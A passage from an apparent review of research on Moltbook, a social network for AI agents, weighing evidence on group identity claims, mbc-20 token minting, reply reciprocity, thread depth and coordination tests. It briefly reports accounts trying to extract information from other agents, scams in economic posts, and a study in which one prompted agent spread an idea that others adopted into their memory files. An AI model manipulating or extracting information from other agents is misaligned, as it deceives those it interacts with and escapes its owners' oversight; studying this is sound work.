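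- It states what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do.

A strong identity claim needed the first feature and at least two of the others. An invented example is "After this ruling, we agents can all be switched off without notice, and the labs owe us a hearing." Greetings and role-play did not count. For comparison, the model also coded 300 posts that were not about an event.

| Subject of the post | Posts | Strong claims | Share of posts | Claims by the most prolific author |
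|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside event | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 33% |
| Law and regulation | 236 | 28 | 11.9% | 46% |
| Security threats | 465 | 20 | 4.3% | 25% |
| Recognition, such as benchmark results | 361 | 21 | 5.8% | 29% |

Agents made strong claims about being a group more often in posts about law than in posts about no event, but the difference was not statistically clear once Cha and Kim allowed for repeated posts by the same author (p = 0.21). The odds of such a claim were 4.35 times as high in posts about law, a difference that chance would rarely produce if every post were independent. But only 26 of the 227 authors in the sample made any strong claim, and two of them wrote 44% of these claims.

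Cha and Kim compare these few authors to the "frame entrepreneurs" of human social movements, the organizers who persuade others to see an event as a matter of shared rights or threats. They add that a few busy accounts whose prompts favor such language would produce the same data. The number of strong claims is also uncertain, because a second language model, Claude Sonnet, rechecked 50 of the 78 and agreed on only 19. At that rate, it would confirm about 30 of the 78.

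These claims rarely went beyond the first step. Most of the coded content describes agents' situation and does not necessarily call for action. Posts about outside events drew 27–60% more comments than other posts, but making a strong claim did not increase comments further. Other agents' later use of the claimants' phrases would be a better sign of uptake than comments, but the study did not test for it.

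### The Network Contagion Research Institute's brief

The Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies how manipulation spreads online, published an early brief titled *Emergent Adversarial and Coordinated Behavior on MOLTBOOK*. According to Li, the institute analyzed about 47,000 posts from the platform's first three days and concluded that whether humans or AI were responsible for posts was "fundamentally ambiguous", because the platform's design left people several ways to influence them.

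This conclusion undercuts the title's claim that the behavior is emergent, because nobody can show that from posts of unknown origin. The adverse and coordinated behavior may well have been real, but operators could have produced it.

Another problem is that the sample of 47,000 posts must come largely from 31 January, the day of the two big floods. Moltbook had only a few thousand posts on 30 January, and Li puts the rate for the next day at nearly 43,000. The floods that *When Agents Talk* documents would alone make up about 15% of a sample that size. The brief is good evidence that humans could steer what appeared on the site, but weak evidence that agents organized themselves.

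### Invention or retelling?

Some observers think the agents built these institutions spontaneously. *Moltbook, Agent Collectives, and the AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell, 2026) argues that interaction between agents gives rise to behavior "not attributable to any single model or prompt". Crustafarianism offers some support for this view, since its tenets address problems specific to agents, such as losing their memory between sessions, and dozens of accounts added to its scripture.

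Others think the agents were retelling familiar stories from their training text, which is full of prophets, founding fathers and robot uprisings. This would explain the speed, since a model trained on thousands of constitutions can quickly draft another. It also fits the wording of some posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a cluster with the keywords "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen", which mix Christian prayer with computing terms. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from training.

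Agents can also influence one another as they repeat ideas. Fortune (2026) points out that a post about robot consciousness enters the context of every bot that reads it and leads them to write similar posts.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and prompted one to spread concern for whales, which it could do only by sending messages. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the other agents began a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memory files. It is unlikely that they would have done this without the messages, so a proposal from one agent can lead others to act. But the researchers had supplied the idea and used an automated search to find prompts that spread well. The successful prompts tended toward the same themes of consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, whatever idea they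 were meant to spread. The models seem to have learned a style for ideas that spread, and much of Moltbook's famous content uses that style.

The retelling account better explains the content of Moltbook's institutions, but the agents could still have coordinated through institutions whose content they borrowed. They did if their shared decisions changed what they did afterward.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a test of this kind. If one of the religions forbade tool calls on the Sabbath, one could check whether its members made fewer that day by looking at the logs on their owners' machines.

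A vote on something arbitrary would be easier to check. A republic could have its members vote on whether to end every post with a 4 or a 7, since no training text favors either digit. If members still used the winning digit weeks later, and comparable agents that had never seen the vote did not, the vote would have bound them. If members praised the vote but kept posting as before, the republic would be only a story they were telling. Anyone could check the result in the public feed.

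## Have agents formed economic schemes?

More than 100,000 Moltbook accounts took part in a token system called mbc-20. A token is a unit of digital property that its holder can keep, sell or give away. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) classed 62.8% of 2,194,643 Moltbook posts from 27 January to 29 March as token operations. The vast majority of these were minting operations, which create new tokens and credit them to someone.

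An account minted by publishing a short text in a fixed format. Apart from a stock title, a typical post consisted of this line:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

### How a post became a token

The line is in JSON, a format that programs can read easily, and it has four fields.

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | mbc-20 | The protocol, or set of rules, that applies to the post |
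| op | mint | The operation, in this case a request for new tokens |
| tick | CLAW | The ticker, which is the token's short name |
| amt | 100 | The amount requested |

The protocol had three other operations. "Deploy" created a new token with a name and a maximum supply, "transfer" sent tokens to someone else, and "link" connected an agent's account to a wallet, which is a blockchain address that can hold tokens. Ayan found at least 29 different tickers.

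Moltbook treated a minting post like any other text and kept no record of token ownership. An indexer, a program outside Moltbook, kept the ledger by reading the posts and crediting tokens to the accounts that published them. An mbc-20 balance existed only because the indexer had recorded it, whereas Bitcoin's ledger is copied across many independent computers. An agent with a linked wallet could later claim its tokens on Base, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, where they became ordinary tradable tokens.

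The reward was small. Zerion's *mbc-20*, an undated price page, lists CLAW at $0.0002089. At that price, a post that minted 100 CLAW was worth about two cents, and all 20.96 million CLAW were worth about $4,380. Established agents could post at most 48 times a day, according to *Punks for Agents, Not Humans*, the website of another mbc-20 project, MoltPunks. At Zerion's price, 48 posts would have earned about one dollar if someone wanted to buy the tokens. People who minted in February could not have known this price and may have hoped for a much higher one. They also risked very little because posting was free.

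The limited supply gave agents a reason to post early. The protocol's documentation gives the example of a token with a maximum supply of 21 million units and a limit of 100 per post, figures that fit CLAW. About 210,000 posts would use up that supply, and accounts that posted later would get nothing.

### Who designed it, and who ran the minting?

A developer who goes by floflo777 published the code for the mbc-20 protocol. Ayan also attributes the protocol to outside developers, not to Moltbook's operators. In *MBC-20*, floflo777 says the protocol was inspired by BRC-20, an earlier standard for recording tokens as text on the Bitcoin blockchain. In the first version of mbc-20, any agent could announce a new token in a post, but only the administrators could create its tradable counterpart on Base. The team behind mbc-20 took 0.5% of every trade in a token's trading pool.

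The developer also offered the protocol as a skill. ClawKit's *official floflo777 mbc 20*, a directory page for the skill, gives the install command and suggests programming agents to mint automatically when market conditions are right.

Minting through MoltPunks hardly required a language model. Under the MoltPunks guide, a human verifies the account on X, and finished Python or JavaScript scripts then publish the minting post. Only Moltbook's test for new posts required some skill with language, because it was a simple sum written in scrambled words, such as "tH/iRrTy" for thirty.

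Ayan writes that minting spread because owners configured their agents for it, and the posting records support this. Of 116,321 accounts that published token operations, 109,959 (94.5%) never posted anything else. An agent that had come across minting in its feed would probably have written ordinary posts too.

A small group of accounts made both token posts and ordinary posts. Among those active for at least a week, 59.1% moved toward ordinary posts over time and 19.0% moved toward token posts. Ayan suggests that owners first set these agents up to mint tokens, which took little effort, and later gave them something else to do. A change of instructions is a simpler explanation than agents moving away from minting on their own, though that is also possible.

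The number of owners is harder to determine. In the data up to 5 February, Zhang and colleagues found one identical minting text 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which they call coordinated manipulation. Repetition is poor evidence of that, because every account that wanted 100 CLAW had to publish the same text. The account names are stronger evidence. Families of accounts such as FloClaw and xmolt repeatedly promoted tokens and tried to extract information from other agents, which led the researchers to suspect that a few operators each ran many agents.

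The daily minting limit on each account also favored owners with many accounts, since an owner who wanted more tokens could simply open another. Owners therefore probably directed most of the minting, though some agents may have joined after reading about it.

### The flood of 9 February

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted mbc-20 posts by searching for their JSON format, which leaves little room for error. These made up 57.2% of the 1,044,201 posts in their data for Moltbook's first month. On 9 February alone, accounts published 356,389 mbc-20 posts, or 96% of all posts that day. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the posting peak on 11 and 12 February, at 148,897 posts a day, because they gathered their data differently.

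| Study | Period | Collection | Posts | Busiest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Ten public datasets, merged | 1,044,201 | 9 February, about 371,000 posts |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | One crawler of their own | 1,312,238 | 11–12 February, 148,897 posts |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | Scripts querying Moltbook's API | 2,194,643 | 9 February, 371,221 posts |

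Ayan's data establish the date. They include 92.8% of the posts that Moltbook itself reported. Ayan collected them separately from the datasets that Feng and colleagues merged, yet the two counts of token posts on 9 February differ by fewer than 100. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler must have missed at least 222,000 posts from that day, unless it assigned them to other dates. Their figure of 148,897 is the most posts the crawler caught in a day, and the true peak was about two and a half times as high.

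Feng and colleagues' data underrepresent later minting, because nine of their ten sources end by 11 February and the tenth is fairly small. As a result, 9 February accounts for 59.7% of all the mbc-20 posts they found, compared with about 26% of token posts in Ayan's longer and fuller record. Both records show a surge that day, but minting also took place on other days.

That day, 73,750 accounts published their first post, 43% of all the accounts that posted in the two months Ayan covers. News of free tokens may have reached many owners at once, or a smaller number of people may have registered accounts in bulk. The posts alone are consistent with both explanations.

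Minting also accounts for much of m/general's size. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 64.1% of its posts as minting, and without them its share of the site's posts would fall from 63% to about 23%. The examples in Moltbook's instruction files therefore explain only part of m/general's size.

### Why a rush is not an agreement

Minters could act alike without coordinating. Each post earned tokens for the account that published it, whatever other accounts did, and every additional minter left fewer tokens for the rest. Minters needed only the format and a working indexer, whereas sellers who fix prices depend on one another to keep to the plan.

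Minters did depend on one another in a weaker sense. A token is worthless if nobody else wants it, so each minter was betting that others would value it, as users of any currency do. But the developers had already set the token's rules, and accounts could adopt them without exchanging a message.

mbc-20 clearly reached the first of the four steps of a coordination scheme, although developers, not agents, made the proposal. Uptake was enormous in the sense that agents used the format, but there is little sign that they committed to a plan with others. Only 8.2% of token posts received any comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary posts, and some of the agents that discussed minting were complaining about it. Owners may have made arrangements elsewhere, such as in chat groups, but those would be agreements between people.

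The posts show no joint action, such as a group of agents dividing the minting among themselves and sharing the proceeds, or holders agreeing not to sell. Instead, accounts performed the same act in parallel, without depending on one another.

Minting fell sharply after mid-February, when Moltbook also banned cryptocurrency promotion from m/general, but in March accounts still published about as many token posts a day as ordinary ones. A script can keep minting even if nobody remains committed to it, and the MoltPunks project suggests that many participants were not committed. More than 8,500 accounts held its 10,000 tokens, which entitled them to claim pixel-art profile pictures if they linked a wallet by 3 March. Shortly before the deadline, only about 26% had linked one. Claiming a picture cost 0.005 ether, Ethereum's currency, so some owners may have decided it was not worth the money.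 Others may never have looked at what their accounts had minted.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, interpret the minting differently. They describe a "spontaneous emergence of memecoin-style token minting mechanisms" across thousands of posts (a memecoin is a token whose appeal rests on a joke or a trend). They conclude that agents can coordinate quickly and on a large scale when actions such as posting bring a direct reward. The Decoder reported this conclusion to a wider audience in *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*.

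The study does not test the claim. Its data end on 8 February, the day before the flood, and exclude any post repeated more than 1,000 times, which would remove the most common minting texts. The researchers are right that rewards matter, since the prospect of free tokens best explains the rush. But the protocol was not "spontaneous", because it had a developer, an installation guide and a trading fee for the team.

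Similar timing would not establish that the minters coordinated. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) record a coordination episode whenever a minimum number of agents act on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes. They caution that nobody has verified these labels. Extending the rule to posts with the same format would flag thousands of minters who had never interacted.

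### Token launches

Some agents went beyond minting and launched their own tokens. Ayan found posts containing commands such as "!clawnch", which tell an outside service to create a token. Base's documentation page *Clawnch Plugin* says that the service behind this command indexes about 140,000 tokens from Moltbook and several other sources. Moltbook's agents launched only some of these, and the page does not give their number.

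A token launch does not reveal who decided on it. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of token launches on the trading site Pump.fun, analyzes wallets instead of creators because blockchain records do not show whether a person, an organization or an automated agent controls a wallet. The same limit applies to tokens that services advertise as the work of agents. Even if an agent did decide to launch a token, it could have done so without other agents.

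The token that made headlines was MOLT, a memecoin that appeared alongside Moltbook. According to DL News's *What is Moltbook?*, it reached a market value of $93 million before crashing by 75%. Publicity on X is enough to explain the rise and the fall. The price is evidence that traders were excited about Moltbook, but it isn't evidence that the site's agents formed a scheme.

### Wallet addresses and scams

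Zerhoudi and colleagues searched posts and comments for cryptocurrency addresses and checked which of them had ever been used.

| Blockchain | Different addresses | With at least one transaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 12,470 | 3,529 | 28% |
| Solana | 19,664 | 1,169 | 6% |
| Bitcoin | 230 | 34 | 15% |

The mbc-20 rules offer a simpler explanation for the thousands of active wallets than a busy market among agents. Anyone who wanted to claim tokens on Base had to publish a wallet address with the "link" operation, and Base addresses have the same form as Ethereum ones. Posting an address was therefore often a step in minting tokens.

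The transactions are not evidence of trade on Moltbook either. In a random sample, Zerhoudi and colleagues found several wallets whose transactions took place long before their addresses appeared on the site. Those wallets probably belonged to people who already used cryptocurrency. The count could also be too low, because a wallet used only on Base would seem inactive to anyone who checked just the main Ethereum ledger.

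The same researchers labeled 48.46% of economic content as malicious, a category that covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse. This amounts to about 101,000 posts and comments, more than half of everything they classed as malicious on all topics. Human experts labeled 44,376 posts, which the researchers sorted into clusters by meaning. A program then gave every other text, including most of the 101,000, the label of the cluster it most resembled. The method handles large volumes well but is risky for repetitive material, because one misplaced cluster can mislabel thousands of near-identical texts.

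The percentage is only a rough indication that scams were common in economic posts. It is also weak evidence about coordination, because an agent can run a scam alone.

### Payments, contracts and pooled funds

Several agents offered financial services to other agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists TipJarBot, described as "Tip MOLT to AI agents", and an agent that offers to launch tokens for others. Li and colleagues counted 3,449 comments on TipJarBot's posts by 8 February, the fourth-highest total of any account. Some of those comments may have been tips, but a comment does not show that money moved or whether an owner had told the agent to send it.

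Other platforms have payments built in. Gleason's *Clawstr* describes a social network for agents with standard Bitcoin payments and no central operator. The announcement describes what agents would be able to do there but does not document any deals between them.

Pooled money is easier to find in decentralized finance (DeFi), the trading and lending services that run on blockchains. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examines AI agents that invest there. Several raised the funds they manage by launching memecoins. Some, notably Eliza/ai16z, adopted rules like those of a DAO, an organization whose token holders vote on how to use its money.

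The agents' tokens lost 93% of their value on average, and early buyers profited at the expense of later ones. These funds were real, but each was built around one agent and funded by whoever bought its token, not by several agents agreeing to invest together. The study attributes the rise in prices to hype about AI rather than to buyers organizing in messaging groups, as they do in some cryptocurrency schemes.

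A contract between two agents would leave more records than any of these cases, including an offer, an acceptance, finished work, and a payment from one owner's wallet to another's. Moltbook has plenty of offers, and mbc-20 had the means of payment, including a marketplace where holders could sell tokens for ether or a digital dollar. But minting dominated the token posts Ayan counted, so transfers between accounts were comparatively rare. Even a recorded transfer would need checking, because an owner moving tokens between their own accounts leaves the same entry as one agent paying another for work.

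## Do agents work together, or only post side by side?

Agents could work together without money, for example by dividing up a task or correcting one another's code in the comments under a post. Researchers have used Moltbook's public record of who replied to whom to study whether agents answer one another and whether those exchanges produce any results.

### Counting returned replies

Reciprocity is the share of directed links that the other side returns. A link runs from A to B if A has ever replied to something B wrote, and B returns it by replying to something of A's, in any thread. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, define it as

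r = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ ÷ Σ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i has replied to agent j, and 0 otherwise. The lower sum counts all links, and the upper sum counts only those with a partner running the other way. Ten replies from A to B still make one link.

In a hypothetical group of four agents, A and B have replied to each other, C has replied to A, and D has replied to both A and B. Nobody has replied to C or D. That makes five links, and two of them (A to B and B to A) are returned, so reciprocity is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.

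Counting pairs instead of links gives 25% for the same network, because contact goes both ways in only one of the four connected pairs (A–B, A–C, A–D and B–D). If p is the share of mutual pairs, the share of returned links is 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is nearly 2p when p is small. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted the same thing.

Estimates for Moltbook vary widely. The highest comes from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers the first three and a half days.

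| Source | Period | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 4.1% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 12 days | About 1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 3.3% |
| Ayan | 61 days | 2.69% |

Holtz's 19.7% is the share of links that were reciprocated. The network had 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs were linked in both directions, and these pairs account for 13,798 of the links. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 18,855 reciprocal cases among 1,151,825 directed links. That is only 1.6%, so their 3.3% must also count both links in each mutual pair. Zhang and colleagues base their 4.1% on "unique interaction pairs", which could mean either directed links or pairs regardless of direction. If they ignored direction, the figure comparable to the other two is 7.9%.

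The 1% figure in *Let There Be Claws* is low mainly because its data contain no replies to comments. A post's author usually answers a commenter by replying to the comment, so the dataset misses the most obvious way to return a link.

Holtz's figure is high partly because the site was still small. Only 6,159 agents had posted or commented, so two of them were more likely to meet again. The API also still returned up to 1,000 comments per post, a limit that later fell to 100, and token minting was not yet common. Ayan attributes part of the later drop to token posts, which received about a sixth of all comments. Most accounts that minted tokens did nothing else, so few of those comments could get a reply.

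### The comparison with humans

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22–60% on human platforms. The 22% is the share of follower links on Twitter that are mutual. Following takes one click and lasts until undone, while a reply has to be written, so the 3.3% and the 22% measure different behaviors. The higher figures come from earlier research on online communities. Holtz, citing a different source, gives 30–70%.

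*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* offers a fairer comparison because it applies one method to both platforms. It covers Moltbook's first six months and the six months in 2008 after Reddit first let users create their own communities. The researchers drew a link whenever one user commented on another's publication, then counted how often each of the 13 possible patterns of links among three users occurred. On Moltbook, it was much more common for one agent to comment on two others' publications with no other links among the three. Patterns in which two users commented on each other's publications were more common on Reddit.

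This study gives no reciprocity percentage, but its totals help explain the difference. An account that never comments cannot return a link, and only 45,507 of Moltbook's 183,565 active accounts (25%) ever commented, compared with 41% of early Reddit's users. The Moltbook accounts that did comment wrote about 390 comments each, against 62 on Reddit, so a minority of accounts spread links across a population that mostly never commented.

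Hou and Ji checked whether such uneven activity fully explains the network's structure. They shuffled the links in a network from 2 February, keeping the number that each agent sent and received the same. Groups of three agents with a mutual link were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones, but so were nearly all other connected patterns of three. The shortage was therefore not specific to mutual links.

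Moltbook's agents seem to answer one another less than people do, though the gap is probably smaller than 3.3% for agents against 60% for people. Low reciprocity makes negotiated plans unlikely, since agents can hardly agree on who does what if nobody replies. Agents could still coordinate in a simpler way, with one posting instructions and others carrying them out without replying. High reciprocity would not prove cooperation either, because two scripts that greet each other every hour would score 100%.

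### How flat are the threads?

A thread is flat if no comment replies to another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads were flat, while De Marzo and colleagues found 13.2%, mainly because they looked at different threads.

Zerhoudi and colleagues included all 519,297 threads with at least one comment. A thread with one comment is always flat, and the typical thread had only two commenters. De Marzo and colleagues included only threads with at least 25 comments, and a thread counts as nested if even one of its comments has a reply.

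A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Ayan found that 93.4% of comments sat directly under the post. Suppose that every comment after the first has the same 6.6% chance of answering another comment. A thread with n comments is then flat with probability 0.934ⁿ⁻¹:

| Comments in the thread | Chance that it is flat |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 50 | 4% |

Real comments are not independent in this way, but agents could behave identically in short and long threads and still produce both published figures.

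Missing data widened the gap. Zerhoudi and colleagues' main crawl missed some nested comments, though they later collected 7,243 busy posts again in full. Any other thread whose nested replies the crawler missed would look flat, so 85.6% is probably too high. De Marzo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving out posts with 100 or more comments, because they could not be sure they had every reply. Those posts hold about 62% of all comments, so neither study describes the largest discussions well.

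The two datasets also cover different periods. De Marzo and colleagues' data run to October, whereas most of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data predate the checklist's step for looking at replies. That may be why 91.4% of authors in the earlier data never commented in their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 60–70% for Reddit.

Even the long threads were usually shallow, with a median depth of three levels, and few went beyond seven. De Marzo and colleagues found that depth grows with the number of comments to the power 0.1, while width, the largest number of comments at any one level, grows to the power 1.1. A thread with ten times as many comments is therefore about 12.6 times as wide but only 1.26 times as deep. As threads grow, more agents reply to the post, but their exchanges with each other hardly get longer.

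Agents often comment on the subject of a post, even if they seldom stay to discuss it. Ayan compared the meanings of comments and posts and found comments closer to their own posts than to random ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that comments mostly do not engage with the post, because the two shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary. But this measure divides the number of different words that both texts use by the number in either, so a short comment scores low even if all its words come from the post. If a post contains 100 different words and a comment repeats 10 of them and adds no others, the overlap is only 10%.

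### Why the statistics look human

In some respects Moltbook looks much like a human platform. De Marzo and colleagues found heavy-tailed distributions throughout, meaning that most items are small and a few are enormous. The number of posts per submolt follows a power law with an exponent of 1.54, which implies that for every 100 submolts with at least 100 posts, about 29 have at least 1,000. If submolt sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do, almost none would be ten times the usual size.

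Attention to a post also fades much as it does on Twitter. The researchers measured the percentage growth in each post's comment count every half hour. This growth fell in proportion to the post's age to the power −1.23, slightly faster than the 1/t decline that earlier research had found on Twitter. A post ten times as old therefore grows about a seventeenth as fast, compared with a tenth under the Twitter pattern. Posts from seven months followed nearly the same curve, so the pattern lasted beyond the platform's launch.

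Upvotes were the main exception. On Reddit, they rise roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook a post with ten times as many comments has only about 6.2 times as many upvotes (an exponent of 0.79). The cause is still unknown. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including hidden downvotes, the author's reputation and contentious subjects. The lack of a voting step in the early checklist cannot fully explain it either, because the pattern continued for months after Moltbook added one.

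These curves can all arise without cooperation. Suppose a feed ranks posts by activity, and each agent comments on something near the top. Each comment keeps the post visible, so the next agent is more likely to see it and comment. A few posts end up with huge threads and most with none, even though no agent has taken an interest in another. Attention to a post can then fade simply because new posts keep pushing it down the page.

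The same caution applies to the small-world structure that Holtz found. Any two agents in the main network were on average 2.91 links apart, closer than Facebook users were in the early 2010s. But sparse networks with a few long-range links often have short paths, whether or not their members have social ties. On Moltbook, a handful of accounts that commented on everything would be enough to link agents that had never interacted with each other.

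The resemblance also weakens when researchers compare the amount of inequality, not just the shape of the curve. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities, on subjects such as philosophy and trading, with Reddit communities of the same name over the same two weeks. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one account writes everything, was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The top 1% of Moltbook authors, about 50 agents, wrote 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% on Reddit.

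On Moltbook, 33.8% of the agents posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit's users. This is partly because five communities made up a much larger share of early Moltbook than of Reddit. Still, the same opinion in two submolts may have come from a single agent.

Heavy tails do not rule out cooperation either. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that used a public wiki in May and June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test, though nobody had asked them to. A model in which agents only copied what they could see reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of agents per page, so the distribution alone would not have shown that the agents were helping one another.

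### Do agents change what others write?

If agents worked together over days or weeks, their contact should affect what they post. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by converting each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. This let them measure whether an agent's posts became more similar in meaning to something it had encountered.

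In one test, the researchers looked at whether commenting on a post influenced an agent to write more similar posts afterward. For each comment, they measured how similar the post was to about 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and 20 it wrote afterward. On average, the later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones, and the changes in similarity were much like those for random posts from the same day that the agents had not commented on.

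Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learned from votes. They split each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten and compared the three highest-scoring posts in each block with the three lowest. An agent that learned from votes would write its next block more like the high-scoring posts and less like the low-scoring ones. Neither shift was larger than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Agents' subjects drifted a little over time, but in no shared direction, and the most active agents drifted least.

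Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". The result fits agents that begin every visit with no history to learn from. It also fits scripts, which probably make up a good part of the sample, because few other accounts would write 40 posts in under two weeks. The test is also demanding, since a person who comments on one Reddit thread may not write differently over the next 20 posts either. The study's baselines are random posts, not human users.

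Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a month of data on 148,000 agents. They found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their later posts moved away from their stated personas. Both conclusions can be right, because an agent can post more without changing its subject, and it can drift from its persona without moving toward whatever earned upvotes. An owner who notices a popular post may also tell the agent to post more, which would look like the agent responding to approval.

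Feng and colleagues did find influence within single threads, where hostile early posts made conflict more likely in the replies. An agent reads the thread before replying, so the text can affect what it writes. Li and colleagues looked for effects many posts later, when that text may no longer be available to the agent. Agents may therefore adapt to one another during a visit but retain almost nothing afterward, which would make it difficult to work together beyond a single thread.

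Li and colleagues looked for lasting leaders, who could help hold a group together, and found none. They ranked agents each day with PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents comment on it. Only a few agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also posted questions on Moltbook asking who the influential users were. The answers did not agree on anyone, and some named accounts or posts that did not exist.

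### Yee and Koh's three tests

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports the most direct test of coordination. Yee and Koh used a public archive of 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents from 28 January to 20 February. They asked whether agents took on different roles, how phrases spread, and whether groups solved technical problems better than single agents.

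To look for roles, they built a network of replies and mentions and described each agent by five features of its position, such as how many agents it replied to and how often it lay on the shortest path between others. A clustering program then sorted the agents into six groups. The largest group, a barely connected periphery, had 84,822 agents, or 93.5%. Another 4,482 were active contributors, 1,322 were connectors, and the remaining three groups had 78 in total.

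The groups were well separated by the usual statistical measure, but Yee and Koh acknowledge that the huge periphery inflates the score. The result distinguishes active agents from inactive ones more than it identifies a division of labor. The network also ignores posts that nobody answers, so an account that minted tokens all day would be grouped in the periphery with one that posted once and left.

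### How phrases spread

Yee and Koh next looked for phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by more than one agent. They treated the earliest post as the source and later ones as adoptions, and found 10,323 such chains. They then modeled how the chance of adopting a phrase depends on x, the number of times an agent has been exposed to it:

log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²

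The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability. For one exposure, the formula gives −4.88 + 0.328 − 0.0074 = −4.56, so p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁴·⁵⁶), which is about 1.0%. For ten exposures, it gives −4.88 + 3.28 − 0.74 = −2.34, so p is about 8.8%.

Yee and Koh describe this as saturation, with each further exposure adding less. That is true of the log-odds, but the probability rises faster at first. By the formula, the first ten exposures add about 8 percentage points and the second ten add 13, bringing the probability to 21.8%. The curve flattens only near its peak of 22%, at about 22 exposures.

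Their other model, which estimates how soon an agent adopts a phrase, gives the opposite result. In a sample of 100 chains, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. One possible reason is that agents likely to use a phrase do so early, so those that reach many exposures without using it are mostly agents that never will. The lower rate would then reflect which agents remain, and repetition itself may not discourage adoption.

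The larger problem is that agents can use the same phrase without picking it up from one another. Two agents can both write "memory file" because both have one. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, and every account that minted the same token had to publish the same words. Matching sequences as short as two words counts all of these as adoption. Yee and Koh point out that it also misses an agent that takes up an idea but words it differently. The curve may therefore reflect how common a phrase was more than whether agents persuaded one another.

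### The 164 group threads

In their last test, Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical threads for signs of group work. A thread qualified if it had at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 threads qualified, about one in 366.

Each thread received a quality score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of four parts:

score = 0.30 × code + 0.30 × comment quality + 0.20 × tests + 0.20 × valid syntax

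A score of 0.5 or more counted as success. Eleven threads reached it, or 6.7%.

| Part of the score | Weight | Average in 11 successful threads | Average in 153 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains code | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Comment quality | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Includes tests | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Valid syntax | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Total score | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

Yee and Koh compared the group threads with technical threads by single agents, matched by submolt and number of comments. The group threads scored much worse, with a Cohen's d of −0.88, meaning their average score was 0.88 standard deviations lower. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average group thread would score below about 81% of the single-agent threads.

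Code accounts for 70% of the score. Suppose three agents work out in plain words why a program keeps crashing, and the fix is to change one setting. Their thread can score at most 0.30 and counts as a failure. A thread containing valid Python reaches 0.50 even if the code is useless and the comments are poor. The syntax check works only for Python, so correct JavaScript could fail it. The comment quality rating depends on length and how positive the wording is, neither of which shows that the advice was right.

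The groups probably also had harder problems, as Yee and Koh warn. Difficult questions attract more agents and stay open longer than easy ones, whose threads end after one good answer. Many single-agent threads may not have been attempts to solve anything. An agent that publishes a finished script and adds notes in the comments would score well, and matching by length and submolt would pair it with a group still looking for a solution. The −0.88 is therefore poor evidence that working in a group made agents perform worse.

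Successful threads had 21 participants on average and unsuccessful ones had 9.4, which Yee and Koh suggest may point to a critical mass. But a thread with more participants is also more likely to include at least one who posts code. The score does not record whether anyone else used the code, so a thread with one agent's script and 20 passing remarks would count as a collaborative success.

Evidence of joint work would be an exchange in which, for example, one agent posts code, another finds a fault in it, and the first posts a corrected version in response. Automated scoring cannot easily detect such an exchange, but 164 threads are few enough for a person to read.

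## How can agents come to act alike without a plan?

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of posting about a certain subject on a given day, and no agent affects another. On average, 50 will post about it. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so on most days the number will fall between 43 and 57. A day with 300 would be about 36 standard deviations above the average, too far to happen by chance.

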